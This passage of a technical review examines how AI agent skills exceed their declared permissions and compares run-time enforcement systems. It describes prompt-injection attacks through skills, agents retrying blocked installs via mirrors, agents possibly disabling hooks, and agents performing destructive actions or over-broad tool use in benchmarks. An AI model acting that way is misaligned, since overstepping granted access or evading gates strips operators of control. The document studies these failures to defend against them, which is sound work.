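Taneja and Weber checked a random 100 of the 705 detected skills by hand. They judged 92 of the detections correct and found no sign of malice in those skills. The errors included commands that downloaded data and passed it to a program that only formatted it. About 72 of the 100 skills probably came from oomol, and none of the errors they describe matches oomol's installation line. If all eight errors came from other publishers, the classifier was right about roughly 70% of the skills it detected from those publishers, and their true total may be closer to 140 than 199.

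The claim that many operators forbid these actions is also based on published standards, not a survey. For example, control 2.7 from the Center for Internet Security requires organisations to allow only authorised scripts to run. Pheo has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it makes a product that checks actions against an operator's rules. Still, a few clear examples are enough to support the main point, and oomol's installation line is one. It is an ordinary installer from a real company, so the scanners had no basis for flagging it as malicious, but a bank may reasonably refuse to let an agent run it.

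A registry can try to decide once for everybody whether a skill is malicious, because that depends on the skill's contents and its author's purpose. Permission for an action varies more, since it depends on whose computer the action runs on, which data it touches and what the organisation allows. A two-person company and a bank can rightly make opposite decisions about the same command.

The same is true of the report skill. Mailing sales figures to the sales team is not malicious, so a good malware scanner should pass it, but the step still exceeds U. A malicious skill could query the orders, write false totals to the correct file and still pass every permission check. The company therefore needs both a malware scan and an admission check.

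The company already knows its own limit, so the admission check can settle part of the permission question in advance. A run-time gate can take into account the later caller's permissions and request, which are unknown at admission. Agents also often run commands that appear nowhere in the skill's document.

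## Indirect tool use and the limits of reading the procedure

A skill can do something nobody approved even when its declaration and procedure list exactly the same tools. Suppose the report skill declares and calls only a query, a script and a file write. If the script sends the report through the company's mail server, the report goes out by email even though the agent never calls the send-mail tool. This is indirect tool use, which means causing an effect without directly calling the tool meant for it.

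An effect here is a change outside the agent, such as a new file, a payment or a message in somebody's inbox. The company left send mail out of D because it did not want the skill to email sales figures, whichever program delivered them.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, point out that an agent can request the same effect through a service's own interface, a shell command, a browser, a database query or another skill. The same function name can also come to have a different effect when the service behind it changes. The admission check can therefore confirm that $A = D \subseteq L$ when all three sets contain the entry "run this script", whatever the script does.

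### Routes to an unlisted effect

An agent with a shell or interpreter can read and change files, contact other computers and start programs, so a declaration that lists either tool covers nearly everything the agent's account can do. Pandey and colleagues conclude that even an accurate declaration cannot show the limits of what a skill does through a shell. For example, the agent making the sales report may want to compare this week's totals with last week's. It has no file-read tool, so it prints last week's report with a shell command. This is sensible, but the skill has now read a file without declaring that it reads files.

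Version 3 of the report skill blocked Claude Code's file-read tool and was supposed to prompt before other shell commands. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of read-only shell commands without a prompt, including ones that print files, so the agent may still be able to print the commission records. A rule that denies access to a particular file is stronger, because Claude Code also applies it to the shell commands it recognises as reading that file. Even this rule does not stop a Python script from opening the file directly. Limiting the agent's web-fetching tool to certain sites also does not limit its network access if it has a shell.

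Permission to run one bundled script is much narrower than permission to use the shell, but the script's name shows little about its effects. The totals script might download the day's exchange rates to add up orders in different currencies, and the declaration would list the script but not the website.

A reviewer also has to find all the scripts. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills from two repositories. Of the 526 with bundled files, only 21 gave the exact path of every file in the skill's text. This test is strict, since a skill that refers to a whole folder would fail it without hiding anything. They also found that 67 skills contained links to something outside their own folder. Pandey and colleagues did find a family of skills with a setup script that no skill file mentions. The script changes the agent's persistent configuration, and their sandbox runs never triggered it.

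The report skill might ask a subagent with its own tools to check the report's layout. If the subagent can send mail, it may send its comments to the report's owner, even though the skill's procedure only asks for a layout check.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes several ways a Claude Code subagent can have more tools than a reviewer expects. It inherits all the main agent's tools if its configuration does not list any. It can connect to outside servers that the main agent cannot use. Turning on its memory also gives it tools to read, write and edit files, because it keeps its notes in files. It can call skills that its configuration does not mention, unless someone removes the tool for calling skills. A company that runs the report skill in a restricted subagent should therefore list the subagent's tools explicitly, leave memory off and remove its access to other skills.

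The main agent may also decide the subagent's access during the task. In the tests in *From Procedures to Permissions*, the larger untrained model scored 96.1% for respecting read-only restrictions, but its workspace permissions were imprecise. A subagent can therefore be correctly limited to reading and still receive many files it does not need.

A skill can also use a tool indirectly by calling another skill. If the report skill's last step is "apply the house-style skill", and the house-style skill ends by publishing the document on the company intranet, the report skill publishes too. Such calls may be common. When Pandey and colleagues ran 6,306 skills in a sandbox, they recorded calls to another skill for 1,479 of them, more than for any other action except writing files. Most skills ran once with no comparison run, so some of those calls may reflect the test agent's habits rather than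 the skills' instructions.

Many agents use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to offer tools to a model. One of those tools may do several things. For example, a document service could offer a "save document" tool that stores the file and then emails it to everyone who follows the folder. If an agent used this tool to save sales figures in a folder with thirty followers, all thirty would receive them by email, even if the skill's permissions excluded email and nobody misused the tool.

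**Instructions fetched at run time.** *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a skill can also send the agent to outside network resources. The report skill might tell the agent to follow the finance department's reporting guidelines on an intranet page. If the department later adds "send a copy to the auditors", the agent may do so. Nobody could have read that line at admission because it did not exist yet. Pandey and colleagues classified 209 of their 4,246 findings from reading skills as untrusted external instructions.

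These routes can also combine, as when the subagent calls another skill whose script calls an external server. *SkillScope* describes a skill's behaviour as the combined result of its metadata, instructions and code, which gives the skill a wider and more varied range of effects than a single tool.

### The edited report script

Suppose the company simplifies the report skill by moving the query, the totals and the file write into one script, `report.py`. The procedure is now a single line, "run `report.py`". The reviewer reads the script, confirms that it does only what the original run did, and approves the command. D and A both contain the command.

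Four months later, a colleague gets tired of people asking where the report is and adds a few lines to the script to email it to the sales team. The colleague doesn't change SKILL.md or its metadata.

| What the company compares | Approved version | After the edit | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Shell | Shell | Yes |
| Command | Run `report.py` | Run `report.py` | Yes |
| Contents of the script | Query, totals, file write | Query, totals, file write, mail | No |
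| Effects | One new file | One new file, plus an email to the sales team | No |

D still matches A by name, but the skill now exceeds U because the original run never sent mail. Removing the agent's send-mail tool would not help, since the script contacts the mail server itself. A Claude Code rule that approves running `report.py` would not help either because, according to Anthropic, such a rule matches the text of the command, which has not changed.

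The admission check in the previous section would catch this edit if somebody ran it again, because it extracts calls from bundled scripts as well as from instructions. It would miss the edit if it read only SKILL.md, or if the company checked each skill only once. It could also miss the new lines if they were in a library that the script imports, since the library may not be in the skill's folder. Pinning every file and library to the exact version the reviewer approved would show that something had changed.

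Zhu and Wang give an example with higher stakes. A user authorises version 1.3 of an invoice-paying skill to make one payment to one supplier. The skill relies on a second skill for bank transfers, and that one is updated from version 2.1 to 2.2. The new version contacts an analytics service and changes the recipient before it submits the payment. The invoice skill's own folder and digital signature are unchanged, so a check of either would pass.

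*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case involving postmark-mcp, a server package that agents used for email. The package behaved correctly for fifteen releases. Then a single added line sent a copy of every outgoing message to an attacker, and the package reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed. Companies that used it had meant to let their agents send mail, so a declaration of "send mail" would have stayed accurate after the change. The declaration would have become false only if it also covered recipients.

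### Documented commands and executed commands

A skill's document can be an incomplete guide to what the agent runs, even when nobody edits it, because the agent writes its own commands. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (September 2026), Taneja and Weber measured how far those commands differ from the documented ones.

Taneja and Weber took skills that ClawHub's scanners had all rated clean, with at most one from each publisher. They kept only those whose documents included something more specific than an ordinary shell command. Claude Sonnet 5 then followed each document inside a disposable container with no access to the host's files or credentials. The company's classifier sorted both the documented code blocks and the agent's commands into 33 types of consequence, such as reading credentials, destroying data or running an ordinary shell command. An earlier run of the study used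 test software that they did not keep.

| | September run | Earlier run |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 39 | 40 |
| Commands the agent issued | 144 | 93 |
| Appeared word for word in the document | 2 (1.4%) | 3 (3.2%) |
| Reworded, with a type of consequence found in the document | 92 (63.9%) | 56 (60.2%) |
| Type of consequence found in no documented code block | 50 (34.7%) | 34 (36.6%) |

The agent rarely copied commands exactly from a skill's document. It checked which version of a program was installed before installing another, added options, or split one documented step into three. A host that allowed only the exact commands in the document would therefore refuse almost everything an agent tried to do.

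Taneja and Weber put more weight on the 34.7%, since a reviewer may foresee a reworded command but not a new type of consequence. They also warn against concluding that static analysis reveals nothing, because all 50 unexpected commands were ordinary shell commands, and none was of a more serious type than those in the document. In this sample, the document was incomplete but not dangerously misleading.

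The 34.7% probably overstates how surprised a reviewer would be. The 50 commands came from only 14 of the 39 skills. An ordinary shell command counts as unexpected only if every code block in that skill's document received a more specific label. The classifier gives each block the most serious label that applies, so a block with an installer and a harmless version check counts only as an installer. If the agent then ran the version check separately, that check could be among the 50. The sample is also narrow, covering one model and a type of document that only about 1% of publishers' skills resemble.

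The result still matters for the admission check because it means that A, as software extracts it from the document, is an estimate. An agent following the report skill might check that Python is installed, list the reports folder, and open the finished file to confirm the totals. Opening the file requires a permission outside U. The company can find most of these supporting commands by running the skill a few times before admitting it, and then decide whether to allow them. Letting the agent read only the file it has just written would be a small, reasonable addition.

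### Effects that need several calls

Some effects come from a combination of calls. The report skill's permission limit allows it to query the orders table, which contains customers' names, and to write a weekly file that the whole sales team can read. If the agent includes the names in the file, it discloses them to people who could not see them before, although neither call is a problem on its own.

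A judge that examines one call at a time cannot catch this, however good it is. Suppose the company lets a skill take at most 100 customer records from the database each week, and the agent sends the same query twice in one week, receiving 60 records each time. The calls are identical, so the judge must give both the same answer. If it approves them, the skill takes 120 records. If it refuses them, it blocks the first query, which was within the limit.

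*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a limit applies to a whole sequence of actions but the check looks at each action separately, some sequence will break the limit even though every action in it passes. The proof takes a sequence that breaks the limit and replaces each action the check would reject with one it would accept, chosen so that the sequence still breaks the limit. The result does not apply to a simple prohibition such as "never send mail", which one call is enough to violate. A check on individual calls can enforce that prohibition, provided it recognises the call as sending mail.

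Lotfi and colleagues describe two cases with no attacker. In one, an agent scheduling traffic on a 5G network moves capacity away from the emergency services a little at a time. Each change passes its own check, but together they prevent the emergency services from recovering within the required time. In the other, a hospital agent discharges several patients early, each for a good reason, but together the early discharges break a rule about total observation time.

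Taneja and Weber acknowledge the same limit in their own product, which checks one command at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones. They say better patterns would not fix this, because the software would have to carry information from one call to the next. It would also need to contain the rule. Lotfi and colleagues find that current monitors do not take their rules from the policies and standards that govern the work, so even a monitor with a complete record of earlier calls might lack the rule for how long a patient must stay.

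An admission check can at least look for risky combinations of permissions. Pandey and colleagues found 397 skills that could both read credentials and reach the network. They also found 628 that combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Skills with either combination could leak data, but these counts are not evidence that any did. People could review 628 of the 6,309 skills individually, but doing the same for the half that can use a shell is hardly practical.

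### Remedies and their costs

The company can start by declaring effects as well as tools. The report skill's metadata could include these lines:

```yaml
metadata:
  limit-effects: "creates one new reports/sales-{date}.csv each week"
  limit-messages: "none, by any route"
  limit-delegates: "no subagents, no other skills"
  limit-instructions: "files in this folder only"
```

A reviewer who reads the edited `report.py` can now compare it with the second line, which it contradicts. *SkillGuard* (2026) already partly does this, with permissions for starting subagents and loading outside content, and an option to deny patterns of shell commands.

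Zhu and Wang propose a more exact form. For each kind of protected effect, trusted software called an adapter translates a request into a standard record. A payment record might contain the payer, recipient, currency and amount, while a message record might contain the channel, recipients and types of data. A payment made through a bank's interface produces the same record as the same payment made through a web form, so the same limit covers both.

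The limit has to treat each approved combination as a unit. Suppose a company lets an agent pay supplier A $500 for a bill and refund customer B $50. If software stored the allowed recipients and amounts in separate lists, it would also permit a $500 payment to customer B. Likewise, permission to mail reports to colleagues and invoices to customers should not allow the agent to mail reports to customers.

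The drawback is that someone has to write an adapter for every service and update it when the service changes, and the guarantee depends on the adapters being correct. Zhu and Wang's system gave the expected result in all 40 of its test scenarios, but those scenarios only test whether the design works as specified, so it may not work with real services. Most skill authors do not fill in the one permission field they already have, so few will describe a skill's effects without help. For a distilled skill, a model could draft the description from the run record and a person could review it.

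The next remedy is to follow each call wherever it leads. Zhu and Wang's software starts with the skill and lists every file, library, tool, model, service and other skill it uses, then does the same for each of those until it finds nothing new. It also records which item calls which. A plain list would not show whether a skill uses a library only through a restricted helper or calls it directly, and a skill that calls it directly may be able to do much more.

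*Metis* (Yu, 2026) gives a subagent only the tools that its parent has and that both the subagent's profile and the particular request allow, minus any that the profile blocks. A skill's declared set should limit the subagent's tools in the same way. In Yu's test, the full protections hid all five forbidden tools from the subagent and stopped an unauthorised action. With the protections off, the subagent could see all five and the action succeeded. Yu tried only one case with the protections on and one with them off, so the result is a demonstration and doesn't establish a success rate.

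Following calls takes time, and any change in the chain can require a new approval. Some links do not exist until the skill runs. It helps to run the skill as well as read it, because the two methods find different things. Pandey and colleagues' two methods together flagged 3,339 skills for risky access, but only 978 appeared in both sets of results. A trial run of the edited `report.py` would reveal the email. If the colleague had made the script send mail only at the end of each quarter, a trial in the wrong week would miss it, but someone reading the code would probably see it.

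The company could also replace the shell with narrow tools, such as a `make_weekly_report` tool that accepts only a date. The tool would run on a separate server, under an account that can read the orders table and create files in the reports folder but cannot reach the mail server. If somebody added a mail step to the tool's code, that step would fail. The protection comes mostly from the account's permissions, since a narrow name alone would be no better than "run `report.py`".

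Narrow tools take effort to build and maintain, and they leave the agent less room to improvise. If the orders table gains a new column, an agent with a shell can adjust its script, but a fixed tool may stop working until a programmer updates it. That is acceptable for a report that is the same every week. For more varied work, the company may have to keep the shell and restrict it at the operating-system level. Anthropic describes limits of this kind that apply to every program a command starts, not only to the agent's own file tools.

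The company should treat anything it cannot trace as undeclared. The admission check already assigns the widest possible permission to a call it cannot resolve. It should do the same for a subagent whose tools are unknown, a web page the agent will read later, and an external service whose effects nobody has described. Each produces an entry in A that D does not cover, so the skill goes to a person. Zhu and Wang refuse such calls or confine them to an environment where the user has authorised even the worst possible effect. Being too cautious here blocks some legitimate work but does not give the skill more authority.

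A permission gate may block or delay many calls. In a test of 53 skills, Taneja and Weber's gate stopped the agent 3.2 times per skill on average, and 85% of the stops were for ordinary shell commands. Allowing those commands to run unattended reduced the average to 0.5 but reopened the broadest route to an unlisted effect. A company that runs the same few skills every week can avoid most of this trade-off by tracing each skill properly once, and again when something changes. A company that installs new skills every day will have to choose between frequent interruptions and a container in which an ordinary shell command can do little harm.

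## Enforcing the limit while the skill runs

An agent's tool call takes effect only when the host program runs it, so software between the agent and the host program can block any call it recognises as outside the limit. It can block even a step that nobody noticed at admission, such as the mail lines a colleague added to `report.py`. Agents rarely copy commands from a skill's document, so the software has to check what each call would do, however it is worded.

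### One call, step by step

Suppose the administrator's agent is following the report skill and asks to write `reports/sales-2026-12-07.csv`. The software at the control point works through these steps:

1. Identify the skill that the agent is following.
2. Map the call to a permission. Here, that is creating a new file whose name fits `reports/sales-{date}.csv`.
3. Look up the skill's declared set (D), the caller's current permissions (C) and the permission limit in the company's own records (L).
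4. Allow the call if the permission is in all three sets, and block it otherwise.
5. If the software cannot tell what the call would do, ask a person, or block the call if nobody is there to answer.

The usable set is therefore D ∩ C ∩ L. The test against L matters when somebody edits the metadata after admission, because D is in the skill's folder and L is not. Without such an edit, an admitted skill's D already lies within L.

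| Call | In D | In C | In L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create this week's report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Overwrite last week's report | No | Yes | No | Block |
| Mail the report, after someone adds mail to the metadata | Yes | Yes | No | Block |
| Run the totals script for the analyst, who has no shell access | Yes | No | Yes | Block |
| Run a command the software cannot interpret | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ask |

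The host can't easily tell which skill a tool call belongs to. It tracks which skills are loaded, but a tool call doesn't record which instruction prompted it. The host could attribute every call in the session to the report skill, but then the limit would also block unrelated work, such as tidying the archive folder. Running the skill in its own restricted subagent is cleaner, because every call from that subagent then belongs to the skill. According to Xia and colleagues, OpenCode's skill-access rules and Codex's invocation policy control only whether an agent may load or invoke a skill.

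The moment of the call is also a good time to check that the code hasn't changed since someone approved it. Zhu and Wang check the skill's own files and its dependencies at each operation. The edited `report.py` would fail this check before sending anything.

### SkillGuard

*SkillGuard* describes a working system of this kind. It borrows the idea of a manifest from Android, where each application has a file listing the permissions it wants. An entry in a skill's manifest names a capability and can add an effect (allow, confirm or deny), a priority for settling conflicts, constraints, and a message for people to read. The report skill's permission to write files might look like this:

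```json
{
  "capability": "file.write",
  "effect": "allow",
  "priority": 10,
  "constraints": {
    "workspace_only": true,
    "resource_scope": ["reports/sales-"]
  },
  "fallback_msg": "This skill may write only weekly sales reports."
}
```

If the software treats the path as a prefix, this entry keeps the skill away from other teams' reports but doesn't stop it from overwriting an old sales report. The published constraints offer no obvious way to limit the skill to creating new files.

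SkillGuard starts each session with the workspace's default permissions and adds a skill's entries when the agent loads it. Before each tool call, it translates the host's name for the tool into a general capability, so one manifest can work with several agent products. It then looks for an entry that covers the capability and whose constraints fit the call. By default it denies anything without a match. (One passage of *SkillGuard* leaves undeclared capabilities to the user, but the tests blocked them.)

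If the matching entry's effect is "confirm", the user can allow the call once, allow it for the session, or deny it. A session approval keeps the entry's constraints, so approving a write to the reports folder does not allow writes elsewhere in the workspace.

Shell commands go through a second check. A separate model with read-only access examines the command and any workspace scripts it runs, and lists the lower-level permissions they need. SkillGuard checks each of those against the session's permissions and blocks the command if the analysis fails. In one example, an attacker adds an instruction to a skill for editing Word documents, telling the agent to run `file_backup.py`, which sends the document to the attacker's server. The skill may run scripts, but its manifest doesn't let it post data to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the command.

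The edited `report.py` should fail the same way, as long as the model detects the mail lines. It might miss them if they were in a library outside the workspace.

### What SkillGuard stopped and what it cost

The evaluation used 50 skills from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs harmless skills with versions containing a malicious instruction. In the "contextual" versions the instruction looks like part of the job, and in the "obvious" versions it stands out. Two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the harmless versions. In each cell, the first figure is without SkillGuard and the second is with it:

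| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0% → 54.0% | 56.0% → 36.0% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24.0% → 6.0% | 48.0% → 14.0% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% → 2.0% | 6.0% → 4.0% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

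Roughly half the successful attacks remained. According to *SkillGuard*, these mostly used permissions that the manifest already granted. One attack told an email skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". The skill needed permission to send email, and the manifest did not limit the recipients. Another told a document skill to replace politically sensitive words. A list of allowed recipients would stop the first attack, but the second needs only permission to edit the document, which the skill must have.

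The tests automatically approved every permission in the manifest, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks. On the other hand, the manifests were unusually good because the researchers wrote them after reading each harmless skill closely, whereas most published skills declare no permissions.

The whole loss in legitimate work came from Codex, which completed 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40, probably because the manifests left out some operations the agent needed. *SkillGuard* calls this a slight decrease, but a company would notice if one task in five stopped working. The tasks came from runs in which the skill contained contextual attacks, so the figures do not measure how SkillGuard affects clean skills.

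SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens on average. Codex's mean running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds, partly because it made new plans after each refusal. Claude Code's fell from 338 to 193 seconds because it tended to stop when blocked.

A distilled skill should lose less legitimate work, since its manifest can start from U and add the supporting commands seen in trial runs.

### A gate based on the operator's rules

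Taneja and Weber's gate uses their classifier to sort each command by type of consequence, then applies the operator's rules for that type, regardless of what the skill declares. For the 13 most serious types, which include running downloaded code and reading credentials, an agent can't act unattended, however good its record of behaviour.

The test of the gate used skills that all of ClawHub's scanners had rated clean but whose documents called for one of those serious actions. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent had up to four turns to install each skill and confirm that it worked. It attempted a forbidden action with 23 of 53 skills, nearly always by downloading code and running it. The gate stopped all 23, giving a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 100% for its block rate. It added a median delay of 67.6 milliseconds per call, mostly from starting a process.

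The gate's own classifier also determined what counted as an attempt, so the 23 would not include any forbidden action it failed to recognise. The result therefore shows only that the gate reliably acts on the forbidden actions it recognises. In a related experiment by Taneja and Weber, a one-line installer failed, so the agent downloaded the script to a file and read it. If the agent had then run the file, the gate would probably have classified each step as an ordinary command.

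A refused agent may also try another route, so each retry needs its own check. One agent's first attempt to install a skill was held for review. The agent tried again through a third-party mirror, and the gate blocked the new command after classifying it as running remote code.

### A server that holds the tools

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) describe Skilder, their company's system for putting all of an organisation's tools behind one server. The agent connects only to that server. At first it sees four general tools and a list of roles, each of which bundles skills, instructions, tools and limits. The agent loads a role with `learn` and uses its tools through `call_tool`. If a tool belongs to no role the agent has loaded, the server returns "ACCESS DENIED". The roles available to a session are fixed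 when it starts, so nothing the agent says can give it access to another role.

In tests of a simulated version of the server with six models and 13 customer-service scenarios, no forbidden call that reached the check went through. This mostly confirms that the simulation follows its own rules. The comparison with agents that could see every tool is more useful. In one scenario, a user claims that a manager has verbally approved deleting some accounts. Agents that could see every tool carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 runs. Agents using Skilder carried out none, because the session did not include the administrator role.

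In another scenario, a customer demands a $1,200 refund from an agent whose role allows at most $500. With Skilder, no agent paid more than $500, although only one tried to. In nine of the 60 runs, however, the agent made a wrong decision that the limit did not prevent, issuing a $500 refund the customer had not accepted instead of passing the request to a manager.

With Skilder, agents completed 198 of 240 ordinary tasks, compared with 229 when they could see every tool. Most of the difference came from two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Ministral 3 14B, which often failed to load the right role.

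One comparison suggests that a check outside the model matters more than loading tools by role. Stettler and colleagues tested a policy that required agents to offer two other remedies before a refund. Agents with every tool and no check issued the refund too early in 9 of 30 runs. When software enforced the order of steps, no agent did, with or without Skilder's roles. The enforced version without roles also completed slightly more tasks than the one with roles, 27 of 30 against 24.

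### Sandboxes with no default access

Most programs can open any file their user can open, but a program in an object-capability sandbox has no such default access. It needs a capability for each resource, like the ones Hardy proposed for the compiler, and it cannot forge one. The totals script might receive a capability to read the query results and another to write the weekly file. Any line in the script that tries to send mail would fail because the script has no capability to reach the mail server.

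*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* sets out the conditions for such a sandbox: no default access, unforgeable capabilities, and a check on every action. If a sandbox meets these conditions, a skill cannot exceed its declaration. The paper leaves building the sandbox to future work, and SkillFortify currently checks skills only before installation.

### What each design has to trust

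Every control point depends on something that the agent must not be able to change.

| Design | Where the check runs | What must be safe from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | Hooks in the agent's host program | The hook settings, manifests and session permissions |
| Taneja and Weber's gate | A hook on the agent's machine | The hook settings, gate program and approval record |
| Skilder | A separate server | The server and the session's list of roles |
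| Object-capability sandbox | The environment that runs the skill | The environment and the capabilities it issues |

A hook is a command that the host runs at a set moment, such as just before a tool call. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with a shell could edit the settings that install their hook, or call a tool in a way the hook does not cover. Their gate signs its records so that later changes to them are detectable, but the signatures don't stop an agent from turning the gate off.

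*SkillGuard* has the same weakness. It lists changing policies and installing hooks among its permissions, so it can refuse attempts it recognises, but a script that edits the settings files could still get past its shell analysis. A better defence is to run the agent under an operating system account that cannot write to those files.

Skilder's check runs on another machine, which makes it harder for the agent to change. The agent can still bypass the check if it has another way to reach the same tools, such as a shell with the database password.

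### Two skills at once

An agent may have several skills loaded. Suppose the administrator's agent loads the report skill along with a notice skill, which writes messages and mails them to customers. Their declared sets are

$$R = \{\text{query}, \text{script}, \text{write}\}, \qquad M = \{\text{write}, \text{mail}\}.$$

If the host pools them, the agent may use any permission in

$$R \cup M = \{\text{query}, \text{script}, \text{write}, \text{mail}\}.$$

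The agent can now query the orders table and mail the results to customers, although neither skill could do both. If the notice skill contains the line "attach the latest orders", it can use the report skill's access to the database. Skilder pools access this way, since the tools of earlier roles stay available after the agent loads a new one. SkillGuard appears to do so too, because its rule requires the session to have a matching permission and does not mention which skill supplied it.

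Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, propose the opposite rule as part of SIGIL. This system keeps audited skills in a registry and uses a trusted loader to check that each one is unchanged. When a request loads several skills, the loader permits by default only what every skill declares, provided the user has those permissions too. Here that leaves

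$$R \cap M = \{\text{write}\}.$$

The user must explicitly approve the other three permissions. Until then, the report skill cannot query orders and the notice skill cannot send notices, although both actions are legitimate. If the skills write to different folders, the intersection loses "write" too. Adding a harmless skill that only gives style advice, and so declares no tools, would also empty the intersection. If the user approves all three permissions for the whole session, the skills share pooled permissions again.

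Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL on 33 malicious skills that exploit other skills and report that it mitigated 90.2% of the attacks. They describe only one miss, which would put the rate at 97%, so the reported figure is hard to interpret. Their claim covers only permissions, and the rule does not stop one skill from misleading another through a shared file or message.

SIGIL itself depends on a tamper-evident registry, a loader that nobody can replace, and an honest majority among the auditors, weighted by reputation.

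A better default is to keep the permission sets separate and check each call against the set for the skill that made it. A call can then use a permission from R or from M, depending on the skill, but the notice skill cannot use the query. Running each skill in its own subagent makes this practical.

Separate sets still don't control the data that passes between skills. The report skill could write customers' names to a file and the notice skill could mail that file, without either exceeding its own permissions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. In its example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent is allowed to send files to the auditor, so a check on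 the final call alone doesn't detect the leak.

The monitor records which data went into each file, and a new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. Before a file leaves, the monitor compares that history with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The strict setting blocks both "violation" and "unknown". The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and with one agent it cut the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%.

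The sales report would be a difficult case because its totals also come from customers' orders. The monitor has to distinguish a sum of order data from a copy of it.

### Relying on the model's restraint

SIGIL's loader puts the permitted set into the model's context. This may be enough if a capable model stays within a limit it knows about. *FORTIS* tested whether ten models choose the least privilege a task requires without being told to.

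The benchmark has 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and file management, arranged in five levels of privilege that the models do not see. In the first stage, with 600 requests, a model reads short descriptions of 20 skills and picks one. The right answer is the least privileged skill that can do the job. In the second stage, with 1,543 requests, the model receives every tool in a skill's area and the skill's full document, which states what the skill may and may not do. The model then picks the tools to use.

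Models failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the time when choosing skills and 45.2% to 66.6% of the time when choosing tools. The wording of the request made a large difference:

| Choice | Kind of request | Failure rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Makes the necessary authority clear | 3.3–16.7% |
| Skill | Suggests a wider scope than it needs | 75.3–87.3% |
| Skill | Uses a verb with several meanings | 33.3–61.9% |
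| Skill | Suggests a need for full control | 17.5–40.8% |
| Tools | Has an obvious minimum set | 4.5–50.9% |
| Tools | A broader tool would need fewer details | 75.0–97.8% |
| Tools | Mentions several targets | 12.2–68.0% |
| Tools | Comes close to the skill's stated limit | 71.1–96.0% |

These rates somewhat exaggerate the danger. The second stage counts any tool outside the minimum set as too much privilege, even one that only reads. Failures also include missing or unreadable answers, which made up about a third of GPT-5.4's failures with tools. The models named tools but never ran them. An explicit instruction to use as little privilege as possible might help, as might a newer model.

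Bigger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.4-mini on every kind of request, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on most of them. *FORTIS* concludes that software outside the model has to enforce the limit, and the results support this even after allowing for the strict scoring. Model restraint still helps, because an agent that rarely tries to exceed its limit causes fewer refusals and prompts.

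### Approval fatigue

A host can ask a person to approve every doubtful call, but people stop reading prompts when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful. A long record of approvals may reflect habit or a deadline more than trust in the agent.

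Many prompts also give the user little information to judge by. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run anything in the script. A prompt to run `report.py` would have the same problem.

Better information helps. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts:

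| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. It is uncertain whether the last prompt was better than the log, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the simplest. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about people who answer prompts all day.

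Having users set rules in advance did not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action.

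Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the decision was often left to a prompt. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in that group, people had approved 133 when prompted. A permission limit taken from a run record avoids some of these prompts because it settles most calls before anyone invokes the skill.

An attacker can also cause fatigue on purpose by making an agent send many approval requests. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this attack always worked against one type of simulated approver when nothing limited the number of prompts. With limits, it worked 45% to 60% of the time under most designs. The systems completed all 97 harmless tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. A separate simulation of fatigue suggested that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

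A well-configured sandbox can safely remove many permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

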